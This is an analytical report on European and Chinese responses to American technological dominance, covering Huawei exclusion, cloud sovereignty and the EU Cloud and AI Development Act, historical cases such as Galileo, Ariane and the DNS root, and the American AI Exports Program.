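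About 30% of the mobile equipment installed in the EU and four neighbouring countries still came from high-risk suppliers at the start of 2026, according to Strand Consult's *European Commission's Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17 Other Critical Industries*. Most of this equipment is in a few companies' networks. About 60 of the EU's roughly 100 mobile networks have none, while Deutsche Telekom's networks in Austria and Greece rely entirely on Huawei.

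In January 2026 the Commission proposed a binding law that would give operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of mobile networks. The law would also let the Commission designate whole countries as security concerns. Suppliers under those countries' control could then lose access to public contracts and EU funding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

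Germany and Spain led the opposition because they wanted to keep these decisions national, and they warned of Chinese retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels' plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, reports that member states gave up the power to designate countries in late November for fear of such retaliation. They still want to be able to ban individual companies, so Huawei remains exposed. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name hostile countries could weaken the EU's influence, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). The law is not final, and Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments also want a more flexible deadline.

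The two sides disagree about the cost. The Commission estimates €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion over three years, or at most about €8 per mobile subscriber. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the chief executives of 17 European operators warn that replacement could use up the money for new 5G and 6G networks and interrupt service. Strand Consult, which has long argued for restrictions, replies that operators in Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands reported no extra costs or delays when they changed suppliers. Those operators could often switch during upgrades they had already planned, whereas companies that recently installed Huawei's 5G equipment would have to discard it early.

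### How Huawei replaced American chips and software

In May 2019 the US also began requiring companies to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei. The core of Google's Android operating system is open source, so Huawei could keep using it, but new Huawei phones could no longer include Google's apps or app store. This mattered little in China, where Google's services were already unavailable. In Europe, Huawei's share of phone sales fell from about 20% to 2%. Rühlig connects the fall to security concerns, but the missing apps and a shortage of chips probably explain more of it.

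The chip controls did the most damage. Huawei designed its Kirin phone processors, but TSMC manufactured them and had to stop in September 2020. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. In August 2023, Huawei surprised Washington by releasing a phone with a new Kirin chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC's process was about five years behind TSMC's. Customers may tolerate that gap more easily in a phone than in the AI chips that Huawei also designs.

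Huawei had announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. Early phone versions could run Android apps. In 2024 the company released a version that could not run them, so developers had to write new apps. Liu and Zhang, who write for a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (2026) that by November 2026 more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running this version or its successors, with over 460,000 apps and services available. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's chairmen, compared the effort to changing an aircraft's engines in flight, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

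Huawei regained first place in China's phone market in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *China smartphone shipments fall 3% in first half*). Its shipments grew in the third quarter, although the whole market shrank by 15.4% (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter*). HarmonyOS had 22% of Chinese phone sales that quarter, ahead of Apple's iOS at 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026).

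Android still had 60%, and other Chinese manufacturers have little reason to leave it because they can still use Google's services on the phones they sell abroad. Like Russia's Mir cards, HarmonyOS is strong mainly in its home market, though Huawei had to compete with Apple for its customers.

### When exclusion gathers allies

Washington was most successful at getting governments to exclude Huawei when they needed American military protection more than cheap base stations. It also relied on Ericsson and Nokia to fill the gap. Huawei was easier to replace because all three companies follow the same standard, which China had helped to write, so customers could keep their phones when an operator changed supplier.

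Equipment already in place had the opposite effect. According to Rühlig, most European operators built 5G as an update to their 4G networks. Updating is easiest with the same supplier, so an operator with 4G equipment from Huawei had a reason to buy Huawei's 5G equipment too. A government that wants to exclude a supplier has its best chance before operators buy, or when their equipment is due for replacement.

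Denying Huawei chips and software helped persuade Britain to ban the company's 5G equipment, and it nearly destroyed Huawei's phone business abroad. But it also forced the company to develop replacements, and its revenue from Chinese customers was enough to pay for them. A company with a small home market might not have survived. The US also used up much of its leverage, because it can't threaten to withdraw Google's software or TSMC's processors from phones that no longer use them.

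## Foreign legal reach and the search for a European cloud

A business that rents computing from Amazon owns none of the machines, so it could lose the service and its files on the same day, whereas a mobile operator that loses Huawei as a supplier still owns its base stations. Amazon also has to obey American law, wherever its customers are. Europeans have worried about this since 2013, yet most of their cloud spending still goes to American companies.

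### Why the location of data does not settle who controls it

Suppose a hospital in Velmark keeps its patients' records with an American cloud company, in a data centre a few streets away. American prosecutors can still demand the records. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them make a provider under US jurisdiction disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it keeps the data abroad, as Chavez explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026). They can use this power only in criminal cases, and they need a warrant to read the content of messages. But they don't need permission from Velmark's courts, and the hospital may never learn of the demand.

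The law's reach depends on jurisdiction rather than nationality, so it also covers foreign companies with a large enough presence in the US, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). A European provider that expands into America may therefore expose its customers at home to the law.

Separately, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government direct American communications companies to help its intelligence agencies monitor foreigners outside the US, without a warrant for each person. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French authorisation. This testimony was about what the law allows and doesn't show that such transfers are common.

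Sanctions, by contrast, usually forbid American companies to serve a named person or organisation, so a provider may have to close an account without handing over any data. Visa and Mastercard cut off Russian banks in 2014 to comply with such rules.

### From the Snowden files to Gaia-X

In June 2013 newspapers published secret files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked. One slide about PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' communications, showed the logos of several American internet companies. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time, describes the commercial damage in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Newspapers first reported, wrongly, that the agency was tapping directly into the companies' servers. President Obama then assured Americans that PRISM did not apply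 to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries.

Foreign customers started looking for European providers, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. The US government declassified documents and added safeguards in 2014. The companies published figures showing they received a modest number of requests. Kerry thinks the distrust lasted despite these steps.

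The EU's highest court gave some of that distrust legal force. Companies may send personal data out of the EU only if it remains adequately protected. The court struck down the Safe Harbour agreement on transfers to the US in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020, because American surveillance law left Europeans' data too exposed. A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, is now before the same court. The rulings gave companies a reason to keep data in Europe, but an American provider storing it there still has to obey American orders to hand it over.

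France and Germany launched Gaia-X in 2020 as a more ambitious answer. The plan was to connect existing providers, though many people expected a European competitor to Amazon. Common rules would let customers compare and combine services and move data between companies, so that many small providers could together do the work of a large one.

Gaia-X mainly produced specifications and labels. It had no data centres and no budget to build a network of them. Its members competed with each other and came to include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The association could agree on rules but could not make its members invest in a common service or make anyone buy one. Small European telecoms firms had combined their products once they shared the GSM mobile standard, but according to the European Commission, European cloud providers became partners of the American companies, stayed in one region or specialised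 in one kind of service.

### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the International Criminal Court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In a more precise statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it was in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for inaccurate evidence about these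 contacts, and it maintains that the court itself decided who could use its accounts, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

These accounts are compatible. The court may have closed Khan's account itself so that Microsoft could lawfully keep serving everyone else. If so, Microsoft has a fair complaint about the headlines, but Khan still lost the account because of American sanctions. But the case involved one person's account, so it is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a whole European government.

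### Who sells cloud services in Europe

European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about 15% since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about half the market in 2017. Their share reached 69% by mid-2021, according to Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*, and 70% in 2024. European companies' local revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

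The 15% was still the best available figure in June 2026, when *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026), a study Amazon commissioned from Copenhagen Economics, repeated it. According to the study, Synergy does not publish its method and seems to leave out finished software sold over the internet, where Germany's SAP is strong. Amazon's worldwide lead is shrinking, but the companies gaining on it are also American. Haranas reports that Amazon lost three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google gained three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

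### What a sovereign cloud protects against

American companies have responded to European distrust with "sovereign cloud" products, and some now use the same label for AI. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud keeps data in Europe, separates its machines from Amazon's other regions and employs only EU residents to run them. Oracle sells a similar service through a dedicated EU company. In other versions, a European company runs the American software. Bleu, a venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Microsoft's services this way.

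One consultancy estimates that list prices are 10% to 30% higher than for an ordinary cloud. The benefit to the customer depends on the threat.

| Arrangement | Court order for data | Surveillance | Order to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud that keeps data in Europe | Little protection | Little protection | None |
| Separate European cloud with an American owner | Doubtful, if the owner can still reach the data | Limits routine access from abroad, but the owner must still obey directives | May keep running for a time without the owner's updates |
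| Either of these, with encryption keys that only the customer holds | Good for stored files, which the provider can't read | Good for stored files, weaker while a computer is processing them | None |
| European operator with American software | Good, if the operator has little presence in the US | Depends on inspecting the software and its updates | Runs until it needs updates or new licences |
| European operator with open-source software | Good | Good against American legal orders, but not against hacking | Good, except for replacement hardware |

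Chavez considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work, because encryption limits what a provider can hand over but does not invalidate an American order to hand over data. Even a European operator may not be enough if the software is American. For example, the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg does not regard Delos, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's software for public bodies, as fully sovereign.

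Fortune reported that Microsoft has also promised to fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. That might delay a shutdown, but Microsoft could lose, and its promise does not bind the government that would give the order. In Clayton and colleagues' model, users stay because the leading power limits itself, and the US government has offered no such limit.

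### Why most customers stayed

Fear of surveillance gave most businesses little reason to leave American cloud providers. A company's service still works after an American agency has read its files, and switching is expensive. Governments could respond with privacy rules, which cost them much less than building data centres.

A European company that wanted to win these customers also had to invest heavily before any of them paid. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025. OVHcloud, one of Europe's largest providers, invested €361 million in its whole financial year, according to the European Commission. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in the EU as in the US.

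Amazon offers around 200 cloud services, and OVHcloud and France's Scaleway around 80 each. Most customers mainly need email, storage, databases and computing power, which European companies also sell, so the gap matters less than it seems. But a customer with more complicated needs would have to combine several European suppliers, each with its own tools.

American companies also attract customers early and make it hard for them to leave. Amazon gives start-ups up to $100,000 in cloud credit. After a few years, a start-up's software depends on Amazon's formats, its engineers have Amazon certificates, and it may have to pay to move its data out. The EU's Data Act now gives customers a right to switch providers, but they still have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

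European cloud companies hold 15% of the market but, like Huawei's AI chips, they protect customers less than their share suggests. They could not take in most of Amazon's customers at short notice, because only 7.4% of the space in Europe's main data centre markets is vacant.

European demand is also scattered. OVHcloud earns 48% of its revenue in France, and Germany's IONOS earned 56% at home in 2024. Countries have their own security certificates for cloud services, so a provider may have to qualify several times. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been working on a common certificate since 2019, but the EU has not adopted it.

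Large public contracts helped the American companies grow. The CIA gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013, which provided steady income and a demanding customer to learn from. In the EU, cloud and AI computing accounted for only 0.34% of the public contract awards published in 2024. Dutch auditors found that more than half of the 1,588 cloud services they examined in their central government came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Russia made public employers pay wages through Mir cards, and European taxpayers paid for Galileo, but no European cloud company had a guaranteed customer on that scale.

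### What the EU now proposes

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed on 3 June, is meant to change this through public purchasing. Member states would assess the risks to their public services and decide which of four levels of protection each service needs. By 2035, the Commission wants every highly critical public use to run on a sovereign cloud and European companies to have 30% of the market.

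The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define the levels. At level 1, a provider must have a legal base in the EU and normally keep its equipment and customers' data there. The European subsidiaries of American companies could probably qualify. At level 2, a foreign-owned provider must also show that its owner can't reach customers' data, disrupt the service or make the provider apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept. An American parent company could hardly promise this while obeying American law, so its subsidiary's chances of qualifying depend largely on how strict the auditors are.

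Level 3 excludes foreign-owned providers unless the Commission approves their country. One condition for approval is an EU decision that the country protects personal data adequately, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The US has such a decision for now, under the Data Privacy Framework. Another condition is that the country's authorities can't use their control over a provider to obtain data unlawfully, which the CLOUD Act would make hard for the US to meet.

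In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) presents an American technology industry association's objection that the bill is unfair to foreign companies. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) argues that the bill would barely affect them because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, level 2 would leave room for American sovereign clouds, and the rules ignore dependence on foreign hardware. Irion's argument is stronger for the market as a whole, although American companies could still lose some of the most sensitive contracts.

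The bill is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments have an equal say in it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as in progress on 18 November. Members of Parliament want it to help European technology companies grow and to give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Commission is also using competition law. In November 2025 it opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms.

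### Whether sanctions and public buyers are changing the market

Some of the obstacles may now be weakening. Unlike surveillance, a shutdown threatens a customer's operations, so the Khan case gives organisations a more direct reason to pay for a backup. In mid-2026 the US government told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called this "another wake-up call". France is replacing American video-conferencing software in its public services, and Finland has postponed moving its election management system to Amazon's cloud.

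European providers have announced investments of more than €45 billion, according to Copenhagen Economics. SAP accounts for €20 billion of this and StackIT, owned by the German retail group Schwarz, for €11 billion. Amazon paid for the study and benefits if regulators believe it faces strong competitors, but the providers had announced these plans themselves. The bill would also let private companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking use similar selection criteria, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). That could give European providers many more customers than governments alone.

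Purchases of sovereign cloud services are still small. The Commission's own sovereign cloud contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, or about €30 million a year in a market of more than €60 billion. Four groups of suppliers won the contracts, and one of them uses Google's technology through a joint venture. Amazon is investing €7.8 billion in its European Sovereign Cloud, so American companies may also win much of the new demand.

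European companies would have to grow much faster than the market to reach a 30% share by 2035. If the market grew by 16% a year throughout, as one forecast expects until 2030, their revenue would have to grow by about 24% a year. Between 2022 and 2025, SAP's cloud revenue grew by 29% a year worldwide, but OVHcloud's grew by only 11%.

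## Which conditions lead to a rival and which to acceptance

Europe has worried about American control of both satellite navigation and cloud computing. It built its own navigation satellites but still rents most of its cloud computing from American companies. Russia took over its domestic card payments in about a year, while Germany, France and Britain completed only one transaction through the payment channel they set up for trade with Iran. The comparison below covers seven cases.

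| Case | Pressure | Access denied? | Cost for the builder | Guaranteed state buyer | Works alongside the old system | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | US power to degrade or deny GPS, then open opposition | No, but deliberate error until 2000 | Modest | Yes | Yes | Runs alongside GPS | 17 years from proposal to first services |
| Russian card payments | Sanctions | Yes | Low | Yes | At home only | Dominant at home, rare abroad | 1 year to reroute payments, 12 for Mir to reach 75% |
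| INSTEX | Sanctions | Yes | Low for governments, high for users | No | In principle | One transaction | Closed after 4 years |
| TD-SCDMA | Royalties | No | High but bearable | Yes | Poorly | China returned to a shared standard | About 6 years from licence to planned closure |
| Huawei's chips and HarmonyOS | Export controls | Yes | High, but home sales paid for it | No | Early versions ran Android apps | Recovered at home, not abroad | 3 years for a new chip, 5 for a separate system |
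| States urged to drop Huawei's 5G | Exclusivity demand | No | Usually bearable | No | Yes | 29 of 70 economies restricted Huawei | 3 years |
| European cloud | American legal orders and sanctions | One official's account | Very high | Not on a large scale | Poorly | European companies hold 15% of their market | 13 years so far |

### What makes a government want a rival

A credible threat of losing access prompted most of these projects, whether or not anyone carried it out. Europe built Galileo even though it never lost GPS. An actual cut-off seems mainly to speed up the response, since Russia and Huawei both acted within months of losing access. The comparison is rough because satellites take longer to build than payment software.

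Some governments want a rival even without such a threat. China developed TD-SCDMA to save on royalties and help its own manufacturers. Fear also does little to help a project succeed once it exists. INSTEX was set up in response to a real cut-off and achieved the least of all the projects.

Lack of restraint by the leading power is only a limited explanation for why rivals emerge. The US stopped degrading GPS in 2000, yet Europe funded Galileo two years later. The US has promised no restraint over cloud services, yet most European customers have stayed. Restraint probably matters most when it comes before a rival project has a budget and supporters, and when the leading power cannot easily reverse it. The US made its restraint over GPS hard to reverse too late to prevent Galileo.

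### What lets a rival succeed

Governments completed the projects they could afford. INSTEX appears to be an exception because it was cheap to set up, but its users risked losing their American business. Foreign banks that accepted Mir faced the same risk. A substitute is feasible only if the government can pay for it and its users can bear what they might lose by using it.

A committed buyer keeps a project going through the years when its product is worse than the established one. Galileo and Mir had such buyers, and European cloud companies do not. The buyer does not have to be the state, since ordinary Chinese customers paid for Huawei's recovery. But a committed buyer is not enough, since China Mobile's forced use of TD-SCDMA mainly kept a poor network in service for longer.

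A rival system benefits when it can run alongside the existing one, because users can try it without giving anything up. Phone makers added Galileo to GPS, and Russians kept their Mastercards while the government rerouted the payments. But the old system usually survives too, so this condition favours hedging over replacement. The leading power can also take away the option of using both, as the US Treasury did when it warned foreign banks against Mir.

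Affordability therefore has the strongest support, as long as it includes the users' costs. Compatibility matters most for a rival that needs foreign users, and a threat better explains when a project starts than whether it works.

### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

Two older cases that were not used to form these conclusions can help test them. In 1964 the US and its allies set up Intelsat, a consortium meant to run a single global communications satellite system. Its American member held 61% of the shares and could veto decisions. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy against helping other countries build communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat.

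France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two such satellites together, called Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to catch up with American technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain prestige, which mattered especially to France. The plan may have helped with the contracts. The share going to firms outside the US rose from nothing on the first Intelsat satellite to between 28% and 37% on the fourth generation. But Symphonie's cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, and a rule that French and German industry must get equal work caused delays.

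The two governments told Washington that Symphonie was purely experimental, but French officials soon said they hoped for a working service. In October 1968 NASA offered to launch the satellites for a fee if both sides agreed that they were experimental. The sponsors took this as a refusal to launch anything commercial, and chose a European rocket that was less certain and more expensive.

ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* presents Europe's decision to build its own launcher as the direct result of US insistence on a "draconian non-compete clause". But European governments had been developing a rocket called Europa since the early 1960s, before France and West Germany agreed on the Symphonie satellite. Venditti (2019) stresses another motive, that European countries could hardly compete in a US-dominated aerospace market without pooling their resources.

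The United States also kept changing its terms rather than refusing outright. In October 1970 the State Department offered to launch a European communications satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. Europeans took this to mean that blocking a launch would require a two-thirds majority. Four months later the department wanted two-thirds to vote in favour, a change that Intelsat's American member and the US aerospace industry had pressed for. A government planning a satellite years ahead could not know which rule would apply.

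In late 1971, the Europeans agreed on how much extra they would pay because of that uncertainty. They would prefer European launchers as long as these cost no more than 125% of the price of foreign ones. If the US refused a launch, they would pay the full cost of the European rocket, including its development.

By then Europa was failing. ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane* recounts that after Europa's last launch failed in November 1971, France proposed a replacement and offered to take on most of the cost and risk, asking its partners to pay 40%. French engineers kept the design simple to avoid overruns. Ministers approved the rocket in the summer of 1973, after a night of bargaining, as part of a package that included a space laboratory for West Germany and a maritime satellite for Britain, which had long preferred to buy American launches.

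André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, later argued that Ariane could never have won approval if the US had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions. That is plausible, given how reluctant France's partners were. The American conditions gave the French a strong argument for a rocket they already wanted, but it still took French money and a good deal of bargaining to make it affordable for the others.

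Europa's collapse left Symphonie without a rocket, so its sponsors asked the United States again. In a June 1974 exchange of notes, *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites*, the US agreed to launch them. France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if that changed.

State buyers paid for Ariane's development, but the rocket needed foreign customers to last. Frédéric d'Allest, the first chairman of the company that sells its launches, recalls in Via Satellite's *The Birth of Arianespace and Commercial Launch Services* (2026) that European governments had too few satellites to keep it in production. Its first order came in 1977 from Intelsat, the organisation whose privileges had caused the quarrel. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, and commercial service opened in May 1984 with an American satellite.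 Operators could try Ariane without giving up American rockets, because they could book each launch separately. By the 1990s Ariane was launching most of the world's commercial satellites.

### How Britain lost American nuclear cooperation and got it back

British scientists did some of the earliest work on the atomic bomb. In 1942 the government moved the project to the United States because of its scale and cost. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it, according to a British Academy chronology. The agreement was secret, and Congress was not a party to it. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country. Andrew Brown notes that the maximum penalty was death.

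Britain's dependence on the US had rested on one president's promise, which a later Congress overrode. In Clayton and colleagues' model, users have good reason to distrust such promises.

But the British programme began before the Act. Officials were planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, and ministers approved a reactor for it that December, eight months before the Act passed. The cut-off mainly removed the option of relying on the US.

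In October 1946 the chancellor and the trade minister objected that the British economy could not bear £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted on a bomb with a British flag on it and won. The following January, the prime minister and five other ministers authorised work on the bomb at a meeting the two objectors did not attend. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) concludes that nobody could have justified the cost economically. It attributes the decision to Britain's sense of vulnerability and wish for independence when the Soviet Union looked threatening and NATO did not yet exist.

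So affordability depends partly on fear, because ministers who think national survival is at stake will pay for things they would otherwise call impossible. The British ministers also had an easier task than the founders of INSTEX in one respect, because the British state was the only customer for the bomb and no foreign users were needed.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and went on to develop a hydrogen bomb. On 24 October 1957 President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law, without waiting for proof that the hydrogen bomb worked. Britain's first megaton explosion came two weeks later. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in early October 1957 probably also made the US government keener to work with allies.

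The amended law let the US share weapons information only with a country that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain qualified because it had gone ahead without American help. The two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Britain soon depended on the US again. It abandoned its own rocket in 1960 and planned to use an American missile, Skybolt, which Washington cancelled in December 1962. Britain then bought the American Polaris missile. The minister Edward Heath told colleagues that the affair had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States". The defence minister replied that Britain could not afford a backup of its own.

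Cooperation also varied over time. According to a British memo described in *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the US withdrew all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, when Britain was not testing weapons. In 1966 British ministers discussed whether giving up their own nuclear capability would end American help altogether. The arrangement has nevertheless lasted, and in 2024 the two countries removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment (IPFM, *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement*, 2024).

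The British bomb partly helped Britain get back into the American system, and China's size and engineering played a similar role in mobile standards. A government may therefore benefit from building a rival even if it later stops developing that rival on its own, though Britain had to keep enough expertise to remain a useful partner.

### Why the domain name system stayed whole

The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. It depends on one master list, the root, which covers endings such as .com and Brazil's .br. The US government oversaw that list until 2016. Other governments disliked this, but no rival root displaced it.

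The best explanation is technical. *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS*, by ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages the root, explains that the root needs a single coordinator because every name has to be unique. If Velmark ran its own root with different entries, the same address could lead to one website in Velmark and another abroad. A phone cannot combine these conflicting results the way it can combine positions from GPS and Galileo.

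A separate DNS root costs little to set up, and private organisations have done it, often to support companies selling domain endings outside the official list. Engineers also ran an experimental one called Yeti-DNS. The Internet Governance Project defended their right to experiment but publicly wondered how much of the project's funding came from China. Almost anyone could build an alternative root, but few people had a reason to use one, so this case separates affordability from compatibility better than most.

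American restraint may have helped too. In September 2016 the US gave up its last direct oversight of the system, leaving ICANN fully in charge, according to Lawfare. According to a commentary on CircleID, the Obama administration justified this as a way to keep undecided countries on its side after the Snowden leaks. AFP (2016) reported that ICANN's head had warned that failure to become independent could encourage alternative networks. But the administration and ICANN both had an interest in making the handover sound necessary, and the system had already lasted about thirty years under American oversight.

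### How far ten cases can be trusted

Ten cases are very few, and most are well known because somebody tried to build a rival. That can make a condition look more important than it is. Suppose 100 governments depend on foreign systems and 89 of them face a credible threat. Nine of those 89 build a rival, as does one of the other 11. A historian who studied only the ten rivals would find a threat behind 90% of them, yet the chance of building a rival was about 10% with a threat and 9% without one.

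Countries that accept a foreign system leave much less evidence of their reasons than countries that build a rival. Most countries use GPS without ever having voted on replacing it, so there are no minutes to show whether their governments trusted the US, could not afford an alternative or never considered the matter. The records of countries that built rivals may exaggerate foreign pressure, because independence is a more respectable reason for spending public money than contracts for local industry.

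Size may also explain why several of these conditions occur together. The EU, China and Russia could all pay for a substitute, provide customers for it and withstand some retaliation. Their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if Velmark tried to build one alone.

Studies of many countries avoid some of these problems, though they measure something different. *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (2026) finds that sanctions are associated with substantial shifts in the currencies that central banks hold. The direction and size of the shift depend on who imposes the sanctions and on the currency, so the result does not show that sanctions generally drive countries out of the dollar. Countries more exposed to trade with China even tended to hold a larger share of their reserves in dollars, possibly because so much trade, including China's, is conducted in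 dollars.

Exporters under sanctions often find other customers. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) cites work by Haidar on the years 2006 to 2011, which found that two-thirds of Iran's sanctioned non-oil exports went to other countries instead. This is strong evidence that coercion can change trading partners, but much weaker evidence about rival technologies. An Iranian exporter who loses a European customer can turn to buyers that already exist in Iraq or China, whereas a country that loses access to a payment network or cloud service may have no other supplier.

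## The American campaign to spread its AI and how other states have answered

In thirteen months the United States used or prepared all three kinds of pressure to influence which AI other countries rely on. In July 2025 President Trump created an inducement by ordering a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department denied access by ordering Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from foreigners. By August the State Department had drafted an exclusivity demand, a letter warning partner countries against also joining a Chinese-led AI organisation.

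A leading power that wanted to exploit other countries' dependence would normally let it build up first, as Velmark's supplier did. The American order came five months before Washington approved its first export packages, so foreign governments saw a cut-off before they saw what was on offer.

### The offer and its conditions

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Kerry, aimed to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". Executive Order 14320, from the same month, made the Commerce Department responsible for promoting exports. According to CyberScoop, the order also sought to spread American "governance models" worldwide and "secure our continued technological dominance". The stated aim of dominance is visible to foreign governments and fits badly with the language of partnership that American officials use abroad.

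The American AI Exports Program carries out the order. It opened on 1 April 2026 with the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had until 30 June to form consortia and propose packages that a foreign government or business could buy more or less ready-made. Each package had to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications, though customers don't have to buy all five.

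| Part of the package | Who may supply it |
|---|---|
| Leadership of the consortium | An American company with its main office in the US and no foreign parent |
| Hardware and cloud services | Normally at least 51% US content by value; proposers must disclose any supplier from a country of concern |
| Data, security and applications | Companies from anywhere except countries of concern |
| Models | Majority American-owned developers, or open-weight models from other acceptable countries if an American-owned company runs and supports them |
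| Local installation and support | Companies from anywhere except countries of concern |

"Countries of concern" mainly means China. The ban on Chinese models applies even if an American company downloads the model and runs it on American machines. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), notes that this excludes DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. But the rules cover only what goes into a package. Velmark could buy a package for its tax office and keep a Chinese model in its hospitals, although a Chinese-owned firm could not help install the American system.

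The 51% rule for hardware is not entirely clear, because the International Trade Administration counts value from US manufacturing, while TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan. Meeting the threshold is neither required for approval nor enough to guarantee it, since the decision ultimately depends on whether the Commerce Secretary considers the package to be in the national interest.

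In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models, as a "national champion". GPPi gives the example of France's Mistral supplying the models for a French package that otherwise uses American technology. France would then have a model that Washington could not switch off, though it would still run on hardware that Washington could refuse to replace. A champion can fill this role only in its home country, so the programme would not help Mistral win the foreign customers it needs to compete with OpenAI. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a leading power gains by keeping other countries' domestic alternatives small, and the home-country rule would have that effect whether or not anyone intended it.

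Approved consortia may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of their export licences, and referrals to government lenders, but the International Trade Administration guarantees none of these. Velmark could choose one of the packages on offer and still have Washington refuse a licence for the chips. The benefits also don't include a promise to the buyer that the service will continue. In the model, that kind of restraint keeps users from leaving.

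### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The programme received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel of the Commerce Department said this was three times the number expected. But GPPi cites a Politico article in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more.

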